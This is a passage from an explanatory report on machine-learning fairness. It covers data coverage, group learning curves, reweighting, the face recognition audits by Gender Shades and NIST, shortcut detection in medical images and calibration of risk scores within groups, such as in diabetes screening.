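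The estimates of p varied widely. For the photos, p was about 0.5, and the other group's images hardly helped. For lesions in older patients, it was about 0.2, so halving the group term would take 32 times as many images. In the three datasets without images, τ was larger than σ and q was larger than p, so the shared term had the larger constant but fell faster as examples were added. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact values, because different values fit the data about equally well. The exponents also differed between groups, so the rule for the best share is only an approximation.

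In one case, adding training examples from another source made the model worse, although the formula predicts that extra examples from anywhere should help or at worst have no effect. SONIC, one of several studies that supplied the skin images, contributed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of SONIC's images were benign. When SONIC was left out of training, the chance that the model ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one rose from 89.0 to 90.5 percent on the other studies.

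A developer must estimate the formula's constants before using it, and Rolf and colleagues tried this with the book reviews. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the curves, and calculated which mix would give the lowest error for the worse-off genre in a new, larger training set. Over ten repetitions, the calculated mix gave a lower error on average for the worse-off genre than either population shares or equal shares, and overall error did not increase.

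But the recommended mix varied greatly from one pilot to another. The recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02 to 4 percent for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost zero to 82 percent for a set of 40,000. A pilot can help plan a collection of about its own size, but it is a poor guide to one eight times larger. Collecting in stages and refitting the curves after each one would be safer.

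### Collecting, reweighting or generating examples

Collecting new examples from the group reduces both the group term and the shared term, so it is the most direct way to fill a gap. But Rolf and colleagues caution that efforts to collect data from particular groups can subject them to extra surveillance or bypass their consent.

Reweighting uses the data the developer already has. Suppose a group is 10 percent of the population but has only 10 of the 1,000 training records. Importance weighting counts each of those records ten times to give the group a 10 percent share of the training weight. The weighted average error is then correct in expectation, but a tenth of the weight is on 10 people, so one unusual person can shift the average noticeably. For a given model, an estimate of overall error from these records would have about 80 percent more variance than one from a sample of the same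 size with 100 people from the group.

Rolf and colleagues prove a general version of this. Unless the weights are already close to ideal, some other mix of data gives an estimate with the same expected value and less variance. The ideal weights depend only on how much the losses vary within each group. If they vary equally in every group, the ideal weights are equal, and the developer should give a group more influence by including more of its members.

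Worst-group training (group distributionally robust optimization) calculates the average loss for each group and adjusts the model to reduce whichever is largest, instead of using fixed weights. Rolf and colleagues tried it only on the two image datasets, where it reduced the groups' errors more than importance weighting did. It sometimes reduced overall error too, for example when older patients supplied less than 20 percent of the lesion images. Importance weighting made little difference on the course and income data and made the book-rating model worse.

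Both methods helped most when one group was very scarce, and helped less as the mix of groups approached the best one. They partly compensate for a gap in the data, but only with the information in the existing examples. They also need group labels for the training data, but not for the people the model is later used on.

A developer can also generate artificial examples. *Chameleon* (Erfanian, Jagadish and Asudeh, 2024) describes a system that does this for images. It chooses what to add with a greedy method like the one used on the COMPAS data. For each addition, it gives an image generator (DALL·E 2 by default) a written description and usually an existing picture from the dataset, with a mask marking the part to redraw. The new image must pass two tests before it joins the training data. Its embedding must fall in the region where most of the dataset's images lie. People also judge whether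 it looks realistic, and the system rejects it if they say yes significantly less often than they do for real images.

Erfanian and colleagues report that the performance gap between groups shrank significantly when they trained an image classifier on the repaired data. Both tests have weaknesses, though. The first test's region of "normal" images is based on a dataset with few members of the group, so the test may reject images of that group. The second test is lenient when there are few judges. Suppose people call 90 percent of real images realistic, and five people judge a new image. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the image passes even if three of the five call it unrealistic.

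Image generators have improved a great deal since DALL·E 2, so realism is probably less of a problem now. It is harder to tell whether 1,000 generated faces from a group vary as much as 1,000 real ones. A generator that has seen few people from that group may produce pictures that are each convincing but too similar to each other. Researchers can test this by training one model with the generated images and another with the same number of new real ones, then comparing their errors on real people from the group. The comparison shows how useful generated images are relative to real ones, which a count of training examples doesn't measure.

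### Gender Shades and the vendors' response

The best-known case of a company filling such a gap began with an audit of three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested them on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and divided the faces into darker and lighter using a six-point scale that dermatologists use. The table gives the percentage of faces that each program misclassified.

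| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women were 21 percent of the test set but accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the errors. For women with the darkest skin type, two of the programs were wrong about 47 percent of the time, which is comparable to guessing at random, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*.

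The generally lower quality of the African portraits could have caused some of this. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistently good and showed both lighter and darker faces. The pattern was much the same there, and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. A gap in the training data is a plausible explanation, but Buolamwini and Gebru could not confirm it because none of the companies disclosed what data they had used.

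The companies released new versions within seven months, and *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. Overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 points, mostly because of that improvement. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively.

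Rolf and colleagues cite this as a case where companies deliberately collected more data on the groups their programs had performed poorly on, and often improved overall accuracy as a result. This fits Rolf and colleagues' model, in which adding data from a scarce group brings the largest gains. But it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the companies may have changed other things too. They also knew about the test by then and could have tuned their programs to do well on it.

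### Official tests of face recognition

Face recognition, unlike guessing gender, involves deciding whether two photos show the same person. A false negative is a failure to match two photos of one person, and a false positive, or false match, is a match between photos of two different people. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has tested face recognition algorithms by demographic group for years. In 2019 it found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates mostly differed by less than a factor of 3.

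False negatives and false positives seem to have different causes. According to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's summary of the tests, false negatives depend strongly on photo quality, so bad lighting of dark skin can produce a gap between groups. False positives differ between groups even in excellent photos, and NIST lists having too few examples of a group in the training data as a possible reason. Adding training data from that group would therefore be more promising for reducing false positives, and improving cameras and lighting for reducing false negatives.

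Some indirect evidence suggests that training data plays a role. In the 2019 tests, most algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but several developed in China did not. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the developer. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that in July 2022 the worst-off group's false match rate ranged from about 6 to over 300 times the geometric mean across groups. All the algorithms compared the same photographs, so the faces alone cannot explain this range. But developers rarely disclose their training data, and they also differ in other ways.

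The gaps have not closed since. Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, reports in the June presentation *Face Recognition* that false match rates still depend on demographics for most of the algorithms submitted. With the same threshold for everyone, a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics wrongly matches about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, a rate more than 200 times as high. The groups differ in age and sex as well as country, and all three affect the result.

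Searching a database makes these differences matter more, because each search involves many comparisons. If the false match rate for one pair is f, the chance of at least one false match among N people is 1 − (1 − f)^N. At the threshold in that example, a young Polish man compared with 500 others like him would have about a 3 percent chance of a false match, while a false match would be almost certain for a Nigerian woman over 65 compared with 500 women like her. Some algorithms do not follow this formula, and an operator would normally set a stricter threshold for such a search.

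NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to its tests of database searches, gives examples from December 2025. In one, the false positive rate is about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women. In another, it is about 19 times higher for West African women. In a third, the rate is at most 3 times that of East European women.

These ratios partly reflect the size of each group in the database, because a larger group offers more chances for a false match. The database holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches happen mainly within groups and increase in proportion to group size, then with groups of equal size the ratio of 200 would fall to about 60 and the ratio of 19 would rise to about 50.

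By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). People were also at fault, since an officer has to act on the match. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but makes the system miss more true ones. NIST notes that a system normally uses one threshold for everybody, because it usually has no way to adjust to the person in the photo. An operator who sets the threshold high enough to protect the worst-served group will therefore miss more true matches in every other group too.

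## Gaps in performance that more examples do not close

The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru audited probably improved their gender classifiers for darker-skinned women by training on more pictures of them. Cases like this suggest the simple argument that a model needs more data from any group on which it does worse.

The argument for collecting more examples has several premises. The difference in performance must be real, not an accident of a small test, and a shortage of examples must have caused it. The new examples must resemble the people the model will serve, and their labels must record the right outcome. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes a US health-care algorithm that failed this last condition because it used the cost of care as a measure of need. Finally, the improvement must justify the burden on the people who supply the data.

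### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) offers a way to check whether a shortage of examples is the cause. It considers many models of the same type, each trained on a fresh random sample of the same size, and divides a group's average error over all these models into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because people with identical records can have different outcomes. Bias, in the statistical sense rather than the sense of prejudice, is the error from the difference between that best prediction and the models' average prediction. Variance is the error from individual models' predictions varying around their average.

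With squared errors, the parts simply add up, and so do the differences between two groups:

gap = |(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|

Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant for repayment, and the error is the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted). For simplicity, suppose also that all applicants in the same group have identical facts on file.

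| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who repay (p) | 0.90 | 0.80 | |
| Average score over many training sets | 0.90 | 0.70 | |
| Standard deviation of the score | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| Noise: p × (1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Bias: (average score − p)² | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Variance: standard deviation squared | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Expected error | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

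More examples reduce variance. If the lender collects four times as many records from group B, that group's variance falls to roughly 0.01 and the gap shrinks from 0.11 to 0.08. Unlimited records from group B would only bring the gap down to 0.07.

A more flexible model reduces bias. Here the average score for group B is too low, perhaps because the model fits one straight line to both groups and group B lies off it. Fitting a curve could remove this error, but flexible models usually have more variance, so they need more data. A larger model also doesn't reliably help the group with worse results. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that larger language models, trained on the same amount of data, had wider gaps in performance between varieties of English.

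Only new variables reduce noise. Suppose the lender starts recording whether applicants have a steady job, and half of group B do. If the applicants with steady jobs always repay and the others repay 60 percent of the time, group B's noise falls from 0.16 to (0 + 0.24)/2 = 0.12. A group can therefore look unpredictable because the lender hasn't recorded the variables that predict whether its members repay.

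Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors across them unless it gets new information or makes worse predictions than it could. In the example, even perfect scores of 0.90 and 0.80 would leave a gap of 0.07. Without new information, the lender could close that gap only by adding 0.07 to group A's error. Chen and colleagues consider it unethical to randomize predictions for this purpose in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

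When a prediction is either right or wrong, the decomposition still holds, but some terms change sign. If most of the models are wrong about a person, variance reduces the error because a few models get that person right. More data can then increase the error by making the models more consistently wrong about that person.

### Learning curves for each group

Nobody knows the best possible prediction for real people, so noise and bias are hard to measure directly. A developer can estimate them indirectly by plotting each group's error against the size of the training set, n. Chen and colleagues fit each curve with a simpler version of the previous section's formula, error = αn^(−β) + δ, where δ is again the error that more data cannot remove.

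The developer sets aside at least a fifth of the data for testing, trains on random subsets of increasing size, and averages the results over many repetitions. If the groups' curves are still falling and converging, variance is a likely cause of the gap, and more data should help. If they level off at different heights, the developer can try a more flexible model. If the gap then shrinks, it was at least partly due to bias. If no model helps, noise is the likely cause, and the developer can decide which new variables to record by looking for types of people among whom the gap is especially wide.

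Extrapolating the curves is risky because the falling part is usually much larger than δ at practical sample sizes, which makes δ hard to estimate. Two such curves can also cross twice, so a gap that disappears at one sample size can return at a larger one. For example, 100/n² + 1 starts above 50/n, drops below it at about n = 2, and rises above it again at about n = 48.

Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. One used 32,561 census records to predict who earned over $50,000. Their model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), missed 45 percent of the high-earning women and 39 percent of the high-earning men, though the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced this gap by 40 percent, and the fitted curves suggest it would be about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. False positives were more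 common for men (11 percent) than for women (3 percent), and the curves suggest that this gap would stay at about 8 points no matter how much data was added. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41 percent of the high-earning women but only 16 percent of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded facts may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

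The second task was to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using notes from the first 48 hours of 25,879 patients' stays. A group's share of the data did not predict how accurate the model was for that group. White patients made up 71 percent of the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3 percent. Some gaps between groups narrowed as the training set grew. For patients whose notes were about cancer, however, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that more data would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead. This advice is plausible but uncertain, because the dataset had only 832 Hispanic patients, and presumably few of them had cancer.

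In the third task, predicting star ratings from 13,244 book reviews, the simple argument was right. Only 18 percent of the reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.36 for those reviews and 0.22 for reviews of books by men. The curves for both groups leveled off near 0.001, which suggests that variance caused the gap. The words of a review probably do not determine its rating so completely, but a more direct experiment supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and gradually added reviews of women's books. As the numbers became more equal, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.

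### Larger and better-balanced datasets

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained on two sets of census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000, and calculated the share of high earners each model correctly identified.

| Year of the data | Records | White high earners found | Black high earners found | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 49,531 | 58.0% | 46.5% | 11.5 |
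| 2018 | 1.6 million | 66.5% | 51.7% | 14.8 |

The second dataset was more than 30 times larger, and the gap was wider. But the data also came from different surveys, and $50,000 was worth much less in 2018 than in 1994, so about 37 percent of the people in the later data earned more than that, compared with about a quarter in the earlier data. A very large dataset can therefore leave a large gap, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

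Ding and colleagues attribute the result to noise. They argue that tasks such as recognizing faces have almost no noise, so enough data can bring the error close to zero for every group. But a person's income depends on much more than the ten facts in the 2018 data. Many medical tasks probably fall in between, since a photograph does not always show whether a lesion is malignant.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested the argument more directly. They further trained partly trained models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 percent. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether this further training used only older patients or none. But a model for skin lesions was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when the further training left that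 source out.

Alloula and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which groups would benefit. Groups that were scarce in the earlier training, or on which the model had been doing badly, did not consistently gain more from a larger share. A better predictor was how far apart the groups' embeddings were in the trained network. If they overlap, what the network learns from one group also applies to the other. The earlier training data were a random sample that could include every group, so this result doesn't show that a developer can safely leave a group out altogether.

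Equal numbers of training examples do not guarantee equal performance either. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces, using the same number of images and the same mix of ages for every racial category. They first trained a separate model on each category to measure how hard it was by itself, then trained one model on all of them. The combined model was less accurate on faces labeled Black than on those in most other categories, and in all but one comparison the gap was larger than the gap between the separate models. Bell and Sagun attribute this to networks learning simple patterns first, which favors the group for which those patterns work best.

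The researchers narrowed the gap by adding the remaining images of faces labeled Black, which gave that category about 1.6 times as many images as each of the others. Showing the network the existing images twice as often also helped, but less. The experiment is therefore evidence against equal group sizes as a goal, and it supports collecting more data from a group on which a model performs poorly.

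### Data from other hospitals

A hospital with few patients from some group often borrows data from other hospitals. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using models that predict deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. For two of the hospitals, they added data from the three others with the most similar records. The accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 33 to 5 percentage points at one hospital and rose from 20 to 45 at the other.

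Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the increase, and the same doubt applies to the decrease. Each test set had 400 patients, so a group that made up 1 percent had only four people. The study's results for overall performance are firmer. Some additions improved it and others reduced it. Differences between hospitals in age, sex and race did not significantly predict how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another.

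In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital system, then added X-rays from a second and tested on both. They grouped the test patients by hospital and by whether they had the disease. Adding the second system's X-rays lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 47 of 108 cases (43 percent), even though the test patients included some from that system.

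The reason seems to be that diseases were more common in some collections than in others. Pneumonia, for example, appeared in 6.8 percent of the X-rays in one collection and 1.3 percent in another. Scanners and procedures leave traces in an image, so a network can detect where the image came from and use that to predict the diagnosis. This makes the network more accurate for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and for healthy patients at the other, but less accurate for everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. Discarding images until the disease was equally common in both collections often helped, but not always.

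### Shortcuts that counts of people miss

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the outcome. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a collection of skin images from two clinics, one of which mainly treated people at high risk of cancer. The clinics used different cameras, and one often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer, and then fail on a photo taken at home with a phone. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports that one model had learned to associate doctors' pen marks on the skin with malignancy, and gave 40 percent more false positives when marks were visible.

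A coverage audit would miss this problem, because the collection could include thousands of men and women of every age and skin color even if nearly all the cancers came from one clinic. More images from the same two clinics would only strengthen the association between rulers and cancer. The developer would need images that break it, such as cancers photographed without rulers and harmless moles photographed with them.

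Both articles are about G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that looks for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain how it works. For each recorded attribute, such as age or image size, it calculates two numbers:

- Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between them, H(Y) − H(Y|A), which is the drop in uncertainty about the label Y for someone who learns the attribute A. The tool adjusts it for chance and for the number of categories.
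- Detectability is how well a network can infer the attribute from the image or text itself. The auditor trains a network to guess the attribute and measures the mutual information between its guesses and the truth.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both numbers are high, because a model can't use an attribute it can't detect. Disease can also make an attribute detectable. For example, if cancer patients are older, a network could predict age from the cancer. For skin images, the auditor therefore trains separate networks on malignant and benign cases.

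Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin images.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original size probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. They remained detectable even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. To estimate how much harm a seemingly small utility of 0.05 could do, the researchers inserted an artificial mark that was as closely linked to malignancy as these attributes were. They then trained a model and tested it on images where the mark pointed to the wrong answer. The model's chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one fell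 by about 20 percentage points. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and always misleading in the test.

Tests of an earlier version of the method give some reason to trust the rankings. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) planted artifacts in medical images and trained hundreds of models on them. The method reliably identified even artifacts that were nearly invisible. However, it can only test attributes that someone has recorded. If nobody noted which photos contain a ruler, the auditor can detect the problem only if another attribute, such as the clinic, happens to reveal it. The method also can't determine whether an association is legitimate. Age, for example, does affect the risk of skin cancer, so an expert has to decide which high-ranking attributes are a problem.

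The zero for skin color means that skin color carried no information about malignancy in this dataset, so it was not a useful shortcut. The dataset could still have too few images of dark skin for a model to learn from, so an auditor needs to count the images for each skin color as well as search for shortcuts.

A shortcut that seems unrelated to people can still harm a group. Drenkow and colleagues also examined medical notes that researchers labeled for stigmatizing language. In two of three tasks, the doctor's specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. But all the obstetrics and gynecology patients were female, and about 95 percent of the pediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty would therefore treat female and Black patients differently without using sex or race directly.

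Other tools look for shortcuts after training. *ShortKit-ML* searches a model's embeddings with several detectors and finds that agreement among them is more reliable than any single detector.

### What targeted collection costs

Even when more examples would help, members of the group have to provide them. In the previous section's example, the best training set took 25 percent of its records from a minority that was 10 percent of the population, so each member of the minority would be three times as likely to be in the data as a member of the majority. The smaller the group, the more often the same people will be asked for their records, photographs or time.

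Consent can also conflict with representativeness. Ding and colleagues value American census data partly because the law requires people to answer some of the surveys, which makes the samples representative. They contrast this with well-known machine-learning datasets whose subjects never consented. If a developer asks for volunteers from a group that has reason to distrust the developer, many may refuse, and those who agree may differ from the rest. Paying people and working with organizations they trust may reduce this problem, but a developer who respects refusals has to accept that some of it will remain.

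Collecting more data from a particular group also raises a surveillance concern, because the developer has to record who belongs to the group. Bell and Sagun acknowledge that collecting this information is often undesirable. A large set of faces from a minority could also help the police or a hostile government track its members. One reply is that leaving people out of the data doesn't protect them from a system that others will use on them anyway, and may expose them to more false matches. This is a good argument for a cancer test that the group wants, or for a system already in use that nobody will withdraw. It is much weaker when the group would rather the system not exist, since better data may make the system easier to justify.

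Chen and colleagues argue that in high-stakes uses the benefits of investing in data often outweigh the costs. Whether they do depends partly on who bears the burden, because the developer mostly spends money while the people in the data give up time and privacy. Before asking anyone for more data, the developer can use existing records to plot a learning curve and see whether more examples are likely to reduce the error. If the curve has leveled off because of noise, the developer will want to know more about each person, such as laboratory results or details of their work. That may require fewer new people, but each of them would have to reveal more.

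## Calibration within groups: whether a score means the same for everyone

The previous sections mostly compared groups by how many errors a model makes on them. But a loan officer or a doctor often sees only a score, such as a 0.7 probability of repayment, and must act on it. They need to know whether a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance for people in every group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define calibration within groups using bins of people who have the same score, v. A model meets the condition if, in every bin, a fraction v of each group's members have the predicted outcome.

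Suppose a lender looks up the 1,100 past borrowers to whom its model gave a score of 0.7.

| Borrowers with a score of 0.7 | Number | Repaid | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Group B | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Everyone | 1,100 | 755 | 69% |

An auditor who checked only the bottom row would probably pass the model, because 69 percent is close to 70. Group A makes up ten elevenths of the bin, so it largely determines the overall figure. Chance is unlikely to explain group B's result. If its true rate were 70 percent, a sample of 100 would contain 55 or fewer repayers only about one time in a thousand.

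The difference affects what the lender should do. If a default costs 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable on average when the probability of repayment is above 0.6, so the lender approves everyone in this bin. Its average gain per loan in group A is 0.25 times the profit on a repaid loan, and its average loss per loan in group B is 0.125 times that profit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a decision-maker in this position has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group. Calibration within groups removes that incentive, though it usually conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ.

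### The calibration gap and sufficiency

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, trace calibration within groups to 1960s research on educational testing, which compared how test scores predicted outcomes in different groups of students. They measure departures from it with the calibration gap, which is the average distance, over all members of a group, between a person's score and the frequency of the outcome among group members with that score. Distances are never negative, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If half of group B had scores 0.15 too high and the other half 0.15 too low, the group's average score would match its base rate, but its calibration gap would be 0.15.

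Sufficiency is weaker than calibration. A score is sufficient if a person's group adds no information about the outcome once the score is known. At each score, the outcome must be equally frequent in every group, but that frequency need not match the score. If 60 percent of the people scored 0.7 repaid in each group, the score would be sufficient but miscalibrated. The sufficiency gap compares the outcome's frequency in a group at each score with its frequency among everyone at that score. Within the lender's bin, the sufficiency gap is about 0.14 for group B and 0.01 for group A, while the calibration gap is 0.15 for B and 0 for A.

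If a score is sufficient but miscalibrated, the lender can correct it in the same way for everyone. The model in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) might need such a correction. It overestimated risk by 10 to 15 percentage points among the tenth of people with the highest scores when it was tested on a different national health survey from the one used to train it. An overall check is enough to find that kind of failure. But if the overestimate differs between groups, a single correction will fix the average and leave the groups' scores wrong.

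Some writers, including Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use "calibration" to mean only sufficiency, which requires that people with the same score have the same risk whatever their group. They give the extreme example of a model whose score is 1 minus the true risk. The model meets this requirement, but a lender who took its scores at face value would approve the wrong people.

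### What good average performance guarantees

Developers usually train a model only to predict well on average. Liu and colleagues prove that this alone can bring a model close to calibration within groups. Their theorem uses the model's excess risk, which is its average loss minus the average loss of the best possible score. That ideal score takes account of everything on file and also of the person's group. For any group,

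calibration gap ≤ 2 × √(excess risk / (group's share of the population × κ))

where κ is a constant that depends on how the developer measures loss. It is 1 for squared error. The same limit applies to the sufficiency gap. The table shows the limit for an excess risk of 0.0009.

| Group's share of the population | Upper limit on its calibration gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.085 |
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 2% | 0.42 |

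An excess risk of 0.0009 is very small compared with the noise in the previous section's lending example, which was 0.09 in one group and 0.16 in the other.

The limit is looser for small groups because they contribute little to an average. With squared error, excess risk is the average squared distance between the model's scores and the best possible ones. A model could score 98 percent of people perfectly and be 0.21 too high for everyone in the other 2 percent, and its excess risk would still be only 0.02 × 0.21², or about 0.0009. If the mistake affected half the population, the same excess risk would allow an error of only about 0.04. (These figures are half the theorem's limits. The factor of 2 leaves room for the sufficiency gap, and the calibration gap doesn't need it when the loss is squared error.)

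The theorem gives an upper limit, so it shows that good average performance does not guarantee good calibration for a small group. It does not show that small groups are miscalibrated, and a group that makes up 2 percent of the population may have well-calibrated scores. The limit depends on the group's share of the population and not on its coverage, so for a given excess risk it would be the same even if the training data held thousands of people from that group. In practice nobody can calculate the limit, because the best possible score for real people is unknown, so the auditor has to check each group's scores against its outcomes.

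Another theorem in the paper does depend on the number of examples. Liu and colleagues construct prediction problems in which any model trained on a random sample of n people has a substantial chance of a gap at least proportional to 1/√(pn), where p is the smallest group's share of the population. The product pn is the expected number of examples from that group, or its expected coverage. Halving this lower bound therefore takes four times as many examples. These problems are designed to be hard, and real ones may be easier.

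Scarce data is only one source of excess risk, which under squared error splits into three parts. Two roughly correspond to the variance and statistical bias from the previous section. The third arises when group membership matters to the outcome but cannot be determined from the recorded data.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on census records of 48,842 people, with a simple model that predicted who earned over $50,000. The sufficiency gaps by race and sex shrank as they added training examples. Leaving race and sex out of the model made little difference, probably because other recorded facts were closely related to them. The evidence is weaker for small groups because it consists partly of overlapping confidence intervals, and a group with few people in each score range has intervals wide enough to overlap with most others.

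### A diabetes model that leaves out race

A diabetes risk score that leaves out race and ethnicity can be accurate overall but wrong for particular groups, because its other inputs may not capture differences in risk between them. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) used survey data on about 18,000 American adults to predict who had diabetes from age and body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. Among people with a predicted risk of 1 percent, about 1 percent had diabetes overall, but the rate was about 2 percent for Asian patients. The model also underestimated risk for Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients.

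Doctors recommend screening above a risk of roughly 1.5 percent, so these errors change some decisions. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5. The model predicts a risk of 1.15 percent, too low for screening, although the true rate for such patients is close to 2 percent. For a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5, it predicts a risk of 1.9 percent, high enough for screening, although the true rate is 1.3 percent. Overall, nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 percent of white patients would have a test whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

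More data from Asian patients would not solve this problem. Suppose that at a certain age and BMI, 2 percent of Asian patients and 0.9 percent of everyone else have diabetes. A model that uses only age and BMI has to give all these patients the same score. If a tenth of the training records come from Asian patients, that score will be about 1 percent. If the developer raises their share to half, the score will be 1.45 percent, which is still too low for Asian patients and much too high for everyone else.

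*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) supports this with a larger study, which used records of 477,558 patients to develop and test diabetes models. About 10,000 of the patients (2.1 percent) were Asian, far more than any coverage threshold mentioned so far. A model without ethnicity still underestimated risk for Asian and Black patients compared with models that included it. In all the models, including those with ethnicity, the scores for these groups were too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The other predictors may predict risk less well in these groups, which a model could learn only from these groups' own records.

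Coots and colleagues added ten other variables to their model, including income, waist size and family history, but the miscalibration persisted. When they added race and ethnicity to age and BMI, the predictions largely matched the observed rates in every group. Assuming a screening test costs $100, including the patient's time, this improvement was worth only about $1.50 per person on average and less than $8 per Asian patient. The benefit was small because most people got the same recommendation from both models, and those whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where the costs and benefits of screening are nearly equal.

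A calibration gap is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself, because an error of one percentage point matters a great deal near a high-stakes threshold but hardly at all far from one. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to other diseases, and the benefit of including race was again smaller than expected, according to HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024). But if screening were rationed so that the United States could test only the riskiest half of adults, the 2023 paper estimates that minorities would gain about ten times as much from including race, because many of the people near the new cutoff would badly need the test.

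People disagree about whether models should include race, and calibration cannot settle the question. Critics worry that race-based predictions reduce trust in medicine and encourage doctors to see race as biological. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) gives hospital leaders criteria for when to keep race or ancestry as a variable. A hospital that removes race from a model should still keep race data for audits, because otherwise nobody could find out that patients in some groups with a score of 1 percent actually have a 2 percent risk.

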